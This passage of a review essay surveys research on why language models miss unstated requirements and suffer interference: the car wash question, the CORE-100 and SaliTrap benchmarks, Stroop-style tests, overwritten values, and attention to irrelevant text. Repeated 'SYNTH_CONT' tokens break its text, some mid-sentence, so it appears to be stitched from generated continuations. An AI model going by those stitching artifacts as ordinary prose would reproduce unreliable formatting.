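Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, citing correlations of at least 0.80 between the two kinds of curve. But the correlations would be just as high if the requirement had halved the effect of distance. For Qwen3-8B, the requirement lowers the score by 8.8 at 10 metres but by only 4.9 on average, so its car wash curve is flatter as well as lower. The main finding holds, because the answer still depends on distance when it shouldn't.

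Another test replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a phrase with the opposite implication. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller effects in both directions. This suggests that the distance has more influence, but the size of the difference means little because the opposite of "100 metres away" was "100 km away", a far more extreme change than replacing a car wash with a coffee.

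The biggest limitation of these scores is that they measure the answer a model would give immediately. Several of the models can write out their reasoning at length first, which would give them a chance to notice that the car has to be at the car wash.

### The same choice with and without the requirement

Li and colleagues also built CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 paired everyday choices that models answer in writing. In one pair, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry, which reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version.

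The pairs help detect models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash question without considering that the car has to be there. It would fail if the errand were to buy a gift card at the car wash, because walking is then the better answer. The paper measures selectivity as the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, minus the rate when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0.

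The last column below covers only the 16 scenarios of the car wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination:

| Model | Demanding option, requirement applies | Demanding option, requirement removed | Selectivity | Correct on car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
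| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – |

The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the same people's ratings decided which pairs to keep.

All ten models in the study assumed a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it chose the demanding option in 18% of the cases where nothing called for it. If the test had included only the case with a requirement from each pair, Opus 4.6 would have ranked first instead of fourth.

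The models mostly missed requirements of the car wash type. GPT-5.4 got essentially every scenario of the other types right, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a tool that can't do the job. gpt-oss-120b passed the original question in the probability test but got fewer than half of the similar scenarios right, as one would expect if its earlier success came from a general preference for driving.

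### Stating the goal first

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether a better prompt fixes the failure. The most successful addition was an instruction to work through four steps called Situation, Task, Action and Result, a format that people use to prepare for job interviews. At the second step, the model has to write down what it is trying to achieve. In a follow-up, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on a newer model and also placed the four steps inside the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching tool:

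| Model | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role, plus facts about the car and where it is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role, plus the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Role, plus the four steps | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The four steps inside the long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
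| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The four steps inside the long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The samples are small, so the 95% interval for 17 correct answers out of 20 is wide, from about 64% to 95%. But the difference between 0 and 17 is far too large to be due to chance.

The older model already had the information it needed. When Jo followed up its wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if the person walked, the model corrected its answer 95% of the time. The follow-up was a leading question, but it would not have helped a model that lacked information about how car washes work.

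With the four steps, the model described the task in terms of the car in all 17 successful runs and in terms of the person in the three failures. This fits the idea that writing down the goal puts the missing requirement into the text, where it can affect the words that follow. However, Jo did not try a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the benefit could have come from reasoning in general. Extra length alone probably doesn't explain it, because the adviser role also led to slower, longer responses, and none were right.

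The long prompt has more than 60 lines, including instructions to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo argues that such instructions make the model answer before it reasons. In one response from a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving. Once the model has written its first answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues.

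This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also gave the model a different role and many other rules, and Jo did not test these separately. Jo also did not give Sonnet 4.6 the question without the prompt. The newer model might have answered it correctly anyway, and then the four steps would explain less of its 100 correct answers in a row.

Li and colleagues found much less benefit from similar prompts. On CORE-100, they asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for success or to break the goal into steps. The only statistically reliable improvement among the twelve combinations of prompt and model was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek-R1's selectivity when it was asked to break the goal into steps.

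GPT-5.4 should have had the most to gain, since almost all its missed requirements were of the car wash type. Breaking the goal into steps raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over all 100 scenarios, which implies a rise from about 47% to 50% on the car wash type. The response format may explain this small gain. Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line, so a model without separate working would have had to answer before listing any steps. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, and stating the goal helps only when it comes before the answer. Moving the choice to the last line would be an easy test.

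### Impossible tasks full of numbers

The car wash question has one conspicuous number. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts with more than one. It uses the term salience bias for a failure in which prominent details lead a model to calculate and overlook what the task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described. Some involve a tool that lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve using a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each prompt contains numbers that make it look like an ordinary planning problem.

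A model passes if it points out that the task is impossible and doesn't go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, passing 54.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, eight models passed fewer than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Pass rates fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. These failures resemble those of older models, which rarely recognised when a planning task had no solution.

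The scores are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the tasks with the help of a strong reasoning model and kept the versions that model failed. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the benchmark has far fewer scenarios than tasks.

In some failures, the model mentioned the problem and carried on regardless. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of the tasks. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But they tested only responses in which the model had already shown that it knew about the problem. The results don't show whether the same is true of responses that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of Claude Opus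 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's.

Telling two models to check whether a task was feasible raised both their pass rates. But SaliTrap has no matching set of feasible tasks, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would also raise its pass rate. CORE-100 shows this risk in DeepSeek-R1. A prompt asking the model to imagine that a key resource was missing hardly changed its accuracy when the requirement applied, but made it choose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often when the requirement was removed.

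### How common such failures are now

All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The best recent evidence comes from Google, where Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The main score is the share of families in which a model would get all four questions right on four tries each, so a single mistake in 16 tries fails the whole family. Results for the top five models and the best Anthropic model were as follows:

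| Model | Single tries | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

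The top five models average 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in particular questions, as Claude Opus 5's were on business tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2% of the questions wrong almost every time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, since they solve nearly every family of questions at least once. That is too generous, because a family counts as solved after one correct answer to any of its four questions. A model that fails the same question on every try seems more likely to lack the ability than to be unlucky.

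Most of the errors have little to do with planning or distraction. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting partly hidden objects or misjudging where an arrow points, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning also helped much less with these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score on maths and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

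The error category closest to the car wash failure is one where the model answers the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepts a false premise. This category accounts for 8% of the wrong answers, or less than 1% of all tries across the 18 models. The figure is approximate because another language model sorted the errors. It may also understate how often models miss hidden requirements, since only nine of the 136 families are about physical common sense, cause and effect or implied meaning. But every question had caused at least one earlier model to fail, so models should do better on ordinary easy questions.

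People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that fewer than three in four people solved. Models seem to have caught up on trick questions too. The SimpleBench team, whose benchmark includes many of them, measured a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. The team once stated on its website that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that line out.

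### A famous puzzle as a test

A model trained after February 2026 may have been trained on the car wash question, its answer and hundreds of comments explaining it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can find unstated requirements. A wrong answer is still informative, perhaps more so than before, because the model failed even though the answer was public.

Publicity cannot explain all the good results. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and they got 85% and 69% of the car wash scenarios in CORE-100 right. There is also little sign that the models had simply learned to answer "drive". If they had, they should have over-applied the requirement most often in car wash scenarios. After the requirement was removed, the ten models chose the demanding option in an average of 19% of those scenarios, compared with 21% to 28% for the other types.

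Small changes to the puzzle, such as replacing the wash with a gift card, can show whether a model has memorised the original answer, at least until the new version becomes famous too. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that models can't learn the answers, but developers can still train on the 112 public questions and on others like them. A higher score after such training might reflect a broader ability or only practice with that style of question. Researchers would need to test the model with a new kind of hidden requirement to find out which.

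## Stroop tests and overwritten facts: when habit or earlier text intrudes

In the car wash question, a short distance pulls models towards an answer that the task rules out. Psychologists have measured a similar pull in people since the 1930s with the Stroop task. A person sees the word BLUE printed in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so well practised that "blue" comes to mind first. *Isolating perceptual conflict*, a methodological analysis of such tasks, explains that people respond more slowly and make more errors when the word and the ink conflict.

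Some researchers show models pictures of coloured words. Others replace the ink colour with a written label. For example, a model might read the word BLUE with the label "red" and have to report the label. The text version loses part of the original conflict because the model only has to report one of two written colours, rather than name a colour it sees and ignore the word it reads, as a person does.

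### The text version

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave the text version to 54 open models with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. They compared the models with 521 people who had done the ordinary task in an earlier study:

| | Correct, word and colour match | Correct, word and colour conflict | Answered with the word under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
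| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

On conflicting trials, more than four fifths of the models' errors were the word itself, so the models were not guessing. But some of them may have misunderstood the task. A high score on matching trials doesn't show that a model followed the instruction, because a model that always reads the word gets all of those trials right. All but three of the models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning steps.

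Conflict raised the error rate by 5 percentage points in people, by 37 in the models as a whole and by about 9 in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Size probably helps, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for the large models' increase minus people's runs from −3 to +14 points, and a regression over all 54 models found no reliable trend with size. The comparison with people is also imperfect because no people took the text version and the earlier study put its participants under time pressure.

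### Long lists of coloured words

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used pictures to give GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Stroop test. PNAS Nexus published the full paper 15 months after the preprint, and the study made headlines in June 2026. The pictures showed lists of one to forty words, and the models were asked either to read the words or to name their colours. The words matched their colours in some lists, conflicted with them in others, and did a mix of both in the rest of the colour-word lists. Other lists contained neutral office words or meaningless strings such as XXXX.

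*AI fails classic attention test*, the PNAS Nexus press release, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on lists of conflicting words was 91% for five words, 57% for ten and 15% for forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. On mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 produced similar results. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports accuracy of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at forty words, but these figures probably come from the mixed lists.

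The scores count individual words, so an accumulation of small errors cannot explain the decline as it can in the Tower of Hanoi. A model with a steady error rate of 9% would name 91% of the colours correctly in a list of any length, so something must make errors more likely as the list grows.

Patel and colleagues blame a lack of executive control, the ability to keep a goal in place and hold back an automatic response. In their abstract, they describe transformer attention as "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* goes further and calls the result a "fundamental, systemic flaw".

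The best evidence that the problem is real is that the models named the colours of the strings of Xs almost perfectly, so they could see the colours and keep their place in the list. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar results, which suggests that stronger models don't automatically avoid the problem. This is compatible with the small effect Hou and colleagues found in large models, since even GPT-4o did well on short lists.

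But the results don't show that the transformer design is the cause. All the models had far more training in reading words than in naming colours, and testing finished models cannot separate the effects of that training from those of the design. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," and he expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists. He argues that they would then have learned this one task instead of acquiring general control. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the design prevents success.

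The models' own earlier answers may also cause errors. Sinha and colleagues found that models without long reasoning made more mistakes when the earlier text contained mistakes. A model that reads a few words instead of naming their colours could therefore keep doing so. This would also explain why mixed lists are harder. When the word RED appears in red, naming the colour and reading the word give the same answer, so a model's earlier answers to matching words don't indicate which rule it should follow. Asking for only the twentieth colour in a list would be a simple way to test this explanation.

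*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) put the question inside the picture along with the coloured word, and the Stroop effect reappeared in models that seemed to have overcome it. The conflict in meaning was the same, so its effect must depend partly on how the model receives the instruction.

The wording of the instruction also affects the results. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to the ink colour or the colour the word names. On 90 pictures where the two conflicted, LLaVA named the ink colour 54% of the time and InstructBLIP 29%. BLIP-2 often gave both colours. More specific prompts changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. All three models are older, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

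Models that run code to analyse the picture tend to solve the whole task. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their eyes to avoid reading the words. That view is reasonable if the aim is to measure inhibition. But as with programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi, the success of code here means that a failure in the model's own text doesn't show what the model can do with tools.

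### Values that keep changing

Facts that were true earlier in the same text can also interfere. If a patient's chart lists blood pressures of 120, 128 and 125, the current value is 125, but the older readings look just like it. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts the recall of newer information.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a stream of labelled words. "Visual art", for example, might be "Braque", then "Pollock", then "Basquiat" and finally "seascape". The main experiment had 46 labels, each of which received between 3 and 400 values, and the updates for different labels were shuffled together. At the end, the model had to give the last value of every label. The prompt listed the labels to track twice, once before the stream and once after it.

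Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of updates)

Suppose a model gets 90% right with 10 updates per label and 60% right with 40. If each fourfold increase lowers accuracy by the same 30 points, the model would get 30% right with 160 updates and none with 640. Each early update therefore lowers accuracy more than each later one. Larger models declined more slowly.

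The attention formula produces a similar curve. As equally strong competitors are added, the correct value's share of the attention weight falls along an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of their number, and the middle of the curve is nearly straight. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a share of attention isn't a chance of answering correctly, and a model has many attention units.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and changed only the number of labels in the question. The stream always had 46 labels with 125 or 350 updates each, for a total of 5,750 or 16,100 entries. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when asked about two labels and less than 5% when asked about all 46.

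This is strong evidence that length alone doesn't cause the failures. It also complicates the explanation based on old values. Each of the two labels that Maverick reported correctly had at least 124 outdated values still in the text. The old values did little harm until the model had to track many labels at once. Wang and Sun treat old values and extra labels as demands on a single limited resource, but the similar curves don't prove this. Asking about each of the 46 labels in a separate prompt would show whether the combined question is the main problem.

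Other results do suggest that the old values interfere. With few updates, most errors were values that the same label had held shortly before the end. With more updates, the models gave much older values and eventually words that had never appeared. Across 30 open models, a model's size predicted its resistance to interference, but the size of its context window (the amount of text it can take in) didn't. Together, the two factors explained only 26% of the differences in resistance.

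Telling a model to forget a label's earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of the wrong answers were values from just before the instruction. A fake conversation worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, an invented answer, and then a message announcing new data, 120 updates before the end. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The models seemed to treat the earlier material as a finished task. But this method would be a poor remedy in practice because it pushes aside all the earlier text, including anything the model may still need.

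The experiments ended in May 2025. Current models might do much better, especially if they can search the text with code.

### Comparing models with human memory

Wang and Sun compare resistance to interference with human working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The comparison has some basis, since similar old information intrudes in both cases and larger models resist it better, as do people with a larger working memory. But in the human studies they cite, adding old information eventually stops doing damage, while the models' accuracy kept falling, and people can also follow an instruction to forget.

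Storage is also very different, because a model still has the list in its input, while a person in a memory experiment has to remember it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that six open models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. Reversing the digits was much harder, with accuracy on 15 digits ranging from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

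In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape. The rule changes several times without warning, so an old rule can interfere with a new one. People usually get 70% to 80% right, and all the models scored well below that, even when the prompt explained a good strategy. The models therefore had a large memory store without the control that often accompanies it in people. De Langis and colleagues also found no human-like correlation between memory and control, though six models are too few to measure a correlation well.

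Hou and colleagues tested the comparison on a larger scale. They grouped 13 psychological tasks by the ability each is supposed to measure in people, such as working memory or cognitive control, then checked whether the groups helped predict the scores of unfamiliar model families. The groups improved the predictions by only 3%, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. This is a reason not to read a Stroop score as a measure of a model's general self-control, though it doesn't prove that models lack the abilities tested.

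### Redefined words and symbols

A definition in a prompt can also conflict with a word's ordinary meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this interference in 11 small open models. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The intended answer is "forest", and the familiar association is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". The study compares the two possible answers in each prompt:

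score = log p(forest) − log p(hospital)

interference = average score with neutral words − score with "doctor"

For Gemma-2-2B, the score was 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", an interference of 8.6. But a score of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". The ordinary meaning of "doctor" had a measurable effect but didn't come close to changing this model's choice, so a test that counted only wrong answers would not have detected it.

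Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed less of it. Interference was stronger when the model already had a stronger preference for the familiar answer, except when a word was redefined as its opposite. The task is a little odd, since "tree" would be a better answer than "forest" to a question about words related to forests. But the neutral prompts share this flaw, so it can't easily explain the difference.

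Wang then copied internal activity from the neutral prompts into the conflicting ones, using five of the smallest models and words redefined as their opposites. Copying the activity at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored almost all of the lost preference for the correct answer. When the activity for the new meaning came from a different example, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the correct answer's likelihood fell even more. So at least in these models, answering correctly requires keeping the new meaning as well as suppressing the old one.

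De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, made the competing meaning much stronger. Their prompts replace digits and arithmetic signs with words, so that an addition reads like a sentence. In one example, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and "word" for the equals sign. The calculation 34825 + 6071 = then becomes:

"what is the capital of France , answer in one word"

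The correct answer is 40,896, but the wording makes "Paris" a tempting answer. Obfuscated planning tasks also replace familiar names, but they use random strings with no associated answer.

De Leeuw and colleagues combined additions with meaningless letters, unrelated words, statements or requests. Each set contained five additions, which every model attempted ten times. The chat models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, always treated the task as addition. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes failed. R1 failed most often, sometimes by working out the sum and then giving a different answer. o1 answered the sentence only when the words formed a request.

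The paper suggests that long reasoning may make models rely more on familiar associations, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. V3 also wrote out its working, so the experiment doesn't compare models that worked through the problem with models that didn't. The paper also prints one of V3's responses as an example of confusion, which contradicts the statement that V3 always recognised the addition. Most responses from the reasoning models were attempts at the sum, and with only five additions per set, one or two unusual sentences could account for much of the result. The finding does show that a misleading sentence can still affect a model that reasons at length.

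### When reasoning overcomes the interference

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* by varying the amount of reasoning. Their tasks use transitive inference (if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C).

There are two ways to work out which of two things is bigger. Someone who knows roughly how large things are can compare a windmill and a toaster directly. Russin and colleagues call this geometric inference, because the model's internal representations place the items in order. Someone who knows only that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe has to combine the statements to compare Leo with Zoe. They call this algebraic inference.

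The two methods should produce opposite patterns as items move further apart in the order. Suppose two learned ranks differ by d, and each has independent random noise with standard deviation s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of ordering them correctly is

geometric accuracy = Φ(d / (s√2))

If the answer instead requires d reasoning steps, errors compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, so algebraic accuracy is p^d, where p is the chance of getting a single step right.

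With s = 1, geometric accuracy rises from 76% at a distance of one to 99.8% at a distance of four. With p = 95%, algebraic accuracy falls from 95% to 81%. Fifteen of 18 language models showed both patterns, as did forty people. They did better at larger distances with familiar items and worse at larger distances with new items.

The researchers then gave language models statements about familiar things, such as the populations of US states. The statements followed the real order, reversed it or shuffled it, and the models had to answer according to the statements. Without reasoning, accuracy was higher with the real order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Accuracy on the reversed order rose with more reasoning in 98 of the 110.

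More reasoning therefore usually reduces this kind of interference, though accuracy doesn't always recover fully. The amount needed depends on the question. Russin and colleagues measured how many tokens a model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy, with a maximum budget of 1,024 tokens. When the order was reversed or shuffled, Qwen3-32B needed more tokens as distance increased. Small networks that the researchers trained themselves needed almost no reasoning steps for questions that followed the familiar order.

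People showed a similar effect. In an experiment with 99 participants, those who read a shuffled order of animals by weight were less accurate than those who read the real order. Only the shuffled-order group took longer as the distance increased.

Experiments that altered Qwen3-32B's internal activity support the idea that it uses two separate methods. Erasing the part that encodes the familiar order made the model worse at recalling that order but didn't harm its answers after reasoning. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the relevant statements harmed its answers after reasoning but not its recall. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from one language model and one topic.

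Reasoning helped less consistently in the other tests. De Langis and colleagues found that it helped two small models ignore the symbols around a central one, but did not help them with card sorting. In Wang and Sun's update task, three of four reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

One explanation is that reasoning helps when a model can easily find the statement it needs. In a reversed list of states, the model can copy the relevant comparisons into its working and follow them one by one. In the update task, it first has to pick the current value from hundreds of similar ones, and if it copies the wrong value, more reasoning won't correct it. But several of the reasoning models Wang and Sun tested ran out of output space at about 100 updates or earlier, so the results don't show how well those models could do with more space.

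## Which explanations fit the cases

Long reasoning usually helps a model follow a reversed list of states, but it rarely helps it pick out the current value from hundreds of old ones. A single explanation is unlikely to cover both results, let alone the planning failures. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations and often combine them. *Planning with Transformers* (2026), for example, interprets early results on renamed puzzles as a sign that models plan from learned associations. It also describes how early errors accumulate and how models base decisions on irrelevant phrases.

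| Explanation | Held by | Prediction | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention gives weight to irrelevant text | Lee and colleagues | Added text does harm even if it is unrelated to the question | Random documents lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores | Llama 4 Maverick finds two current values among thousands of old ones |
| Learned associations override stated rules | Valmeekam and colleagues | Errors follow the familiar meaning | Distance sways answers to the car wash question | Gemini 3.1 Pro solves only 6% fewer planning tasks with random names |
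| Small step errors compound | Sinha and colleagues | Success falls with the number of steps, even with the method supplied | Tower of Hanoi | River Crossing goes wrong as early as move 4 |
| Models choose greedily | *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* | The first move looks good and leads somewhere bad | Moves in four-in-a-row | Vehicle assignments in AlgoWorlds are optimal in about 90% of runs |
| Training has concentrated on maths and code | Liu and colleagues | Models do well in those subjects and badly elsewhere | General365 scores are far below those in competition maths | A clause about small kiwis spoils school arithmetic |
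| The tests create the failure | OpenAI, on ARC-AGI-3 | The failure disappears when the test changes | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% in one setup and over 98% in another | Irrelevant details in human-checked pictures still cost GPT-5 3.5 points |

Each explanation has at least one case that supports it and at least one that counts against it, so it is useful to ask how much each one explains. New experiments on models' internal workings help most with assessing the first explanation.

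### What irrelevant text does inside a model

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant statistics. The model's attention to the padding was far higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, and the errors may have come first and led the model back to the padding.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, went further and changed the models' internal activity. In one example, they put various texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the raw score for the correct next word, "Berlin", changed. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8, probably by showing the model what kind of answer to give. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2, and a sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3. Models turn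 scores into probabilities with the exponential function, so a fall of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against an unaffected word to about a tenth of what they were. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, only slightly more than the sentence about computers did.

The irrelevant text left the model's internal information about the subject of the question almost unchanged. The researchers traced part of the damage to a small set of attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer. These heads attended partly to the irrelevant text and passed on words related to it, but this had almost no direct effect on the right answer's score. That score fell because the same heads contributed less from the question itself. This fits how attention works, since a head's weights must add up to one and any weight on the irrelevant text leaves less for the rest. But the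 evidence is correlational, because the measurements show only how closely a head's output matches a particular word.

For a causal test, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model produced its next token. If a head gave a share *a* of its attention to the blocked text, the weight of every other token becomes

new weight = old weight / (1 − a)

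A head that gave 30% of its attention to the blocked text therefore gives each remaining token about 43% more attention. Blocking the text restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors in four tasks, including maths word problems and questions about medical abstracts. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so the same heads seem to matter in very different tasks. Blocking 20 heads restored only 31%, probably because the larger set included heads that also attend to useful context.

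This is good evidence that attention to irrelevant text causes part of the harm. However, the four models are base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without the later training that produces a chatbot or a reasoning model. The method also requires someone to mark where the context is, and it cannot distinguish relevant parts from irrelevant ones.

Attention to the irrelevant text at the last moment also explains only part of the interference. When the researchers blocked all the heads in the middle layers from attending to that text, the score for the right answer rose by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a clean run restored 41% to 90% of the lost score. Much of the interference must therefore reach the answer less directly.

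The paper's most impressive figure, a 97.6% recovery, is less informative. To get it, the researchers replaced the model's entire internal state at the final position, in one layer, with the state from a run without distractors. Most of the accuracy should return after such a complete replacement. The result shows where in the model the distractors' effect ends up, but it doesn't explain how they produce that effect.

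### Misspelt words and misplaced attention

If misplaced attention caused most errors, correcting it should help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding typing errors to one word in ten, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two letters. On school arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Fillers such as "um" hardly affected accuracy. Misspelt words split into unusual tokens, which often received disproportionate attention.

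Zhu and colleagues then tested the attention pattern separately from the words. When a model read misspelt words but used the attention pattern from the correctly spelt problem, it did even worse, because attending to the right word is little use if the model can't read it. Llama-3.1-8B had lost 34 points to the misspellings, and it lost about another 14 when they corrected only its attention. Correcting both the words and the attention restored between 45% and 71% of the loss in three of the four models, although the margins of error are wide because each condition had only 100 problems.

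The amount of attention the misspellings received also did not predict how much accuracy fell. In problems that already contained an irrelevant sentence, misspelling words in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while misspelling words in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, even though the misspellings drew attention in both cases. Reducing attention to odd-looking tokens in general lowered accuracy on arithmetic by up to 31 points, because the model had been using the fragments to identify the words. Blocking attention therefore helps only if the blocked text contains nothing needed to solve the problem.

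Some of these failures come from the test itself. When a letter swap changed a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which creates a different problem, and a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that nothing in the altered text reveals the original number, so these cases are poor evidence of weak reasoning.

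### The same sentences in a different order

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, changed how problems were presented without changing the questions. Psychologists use "extraneous load" for the effort caused by how a task is presented. Each prompt contained several small problems, and the model had to answer one. Five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters solved an average of 89.5% of the maths problems when the sentences were in order. Shuffling the sentences within each problem lowered this to 76.3%, and shuffling them across problems lowered it to 55.1%.

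Shuffling adds no text, so extra tokens taking up attention cannot explain this 34-point loss. The model has to work out which sentences belong together and in what order. The test is fair only if the order can be recovered, since doubling Amy's money and then spending $2 gives a different total from spending $2 and then doubling the rest. Gupta and colleagues state that the shuffled problems are still solvable, but they didn't try them on people.

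Side tasks did less harm. Remembering three words while solving a maths problem made no difference, but counting keywords lowered scores by 6 points and doing extra arithmetic lowered them by 3. In analogy puzzles, where the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples, each side task lowered scores by 4 to 7 points. Distractors that resembled the target problem also lowered scores in maths and analogies, but not in a third task, where the names in the question identified the right chain of statements. This suggests that similar distractors do most harm when the model can't easily tell them from the target problem.

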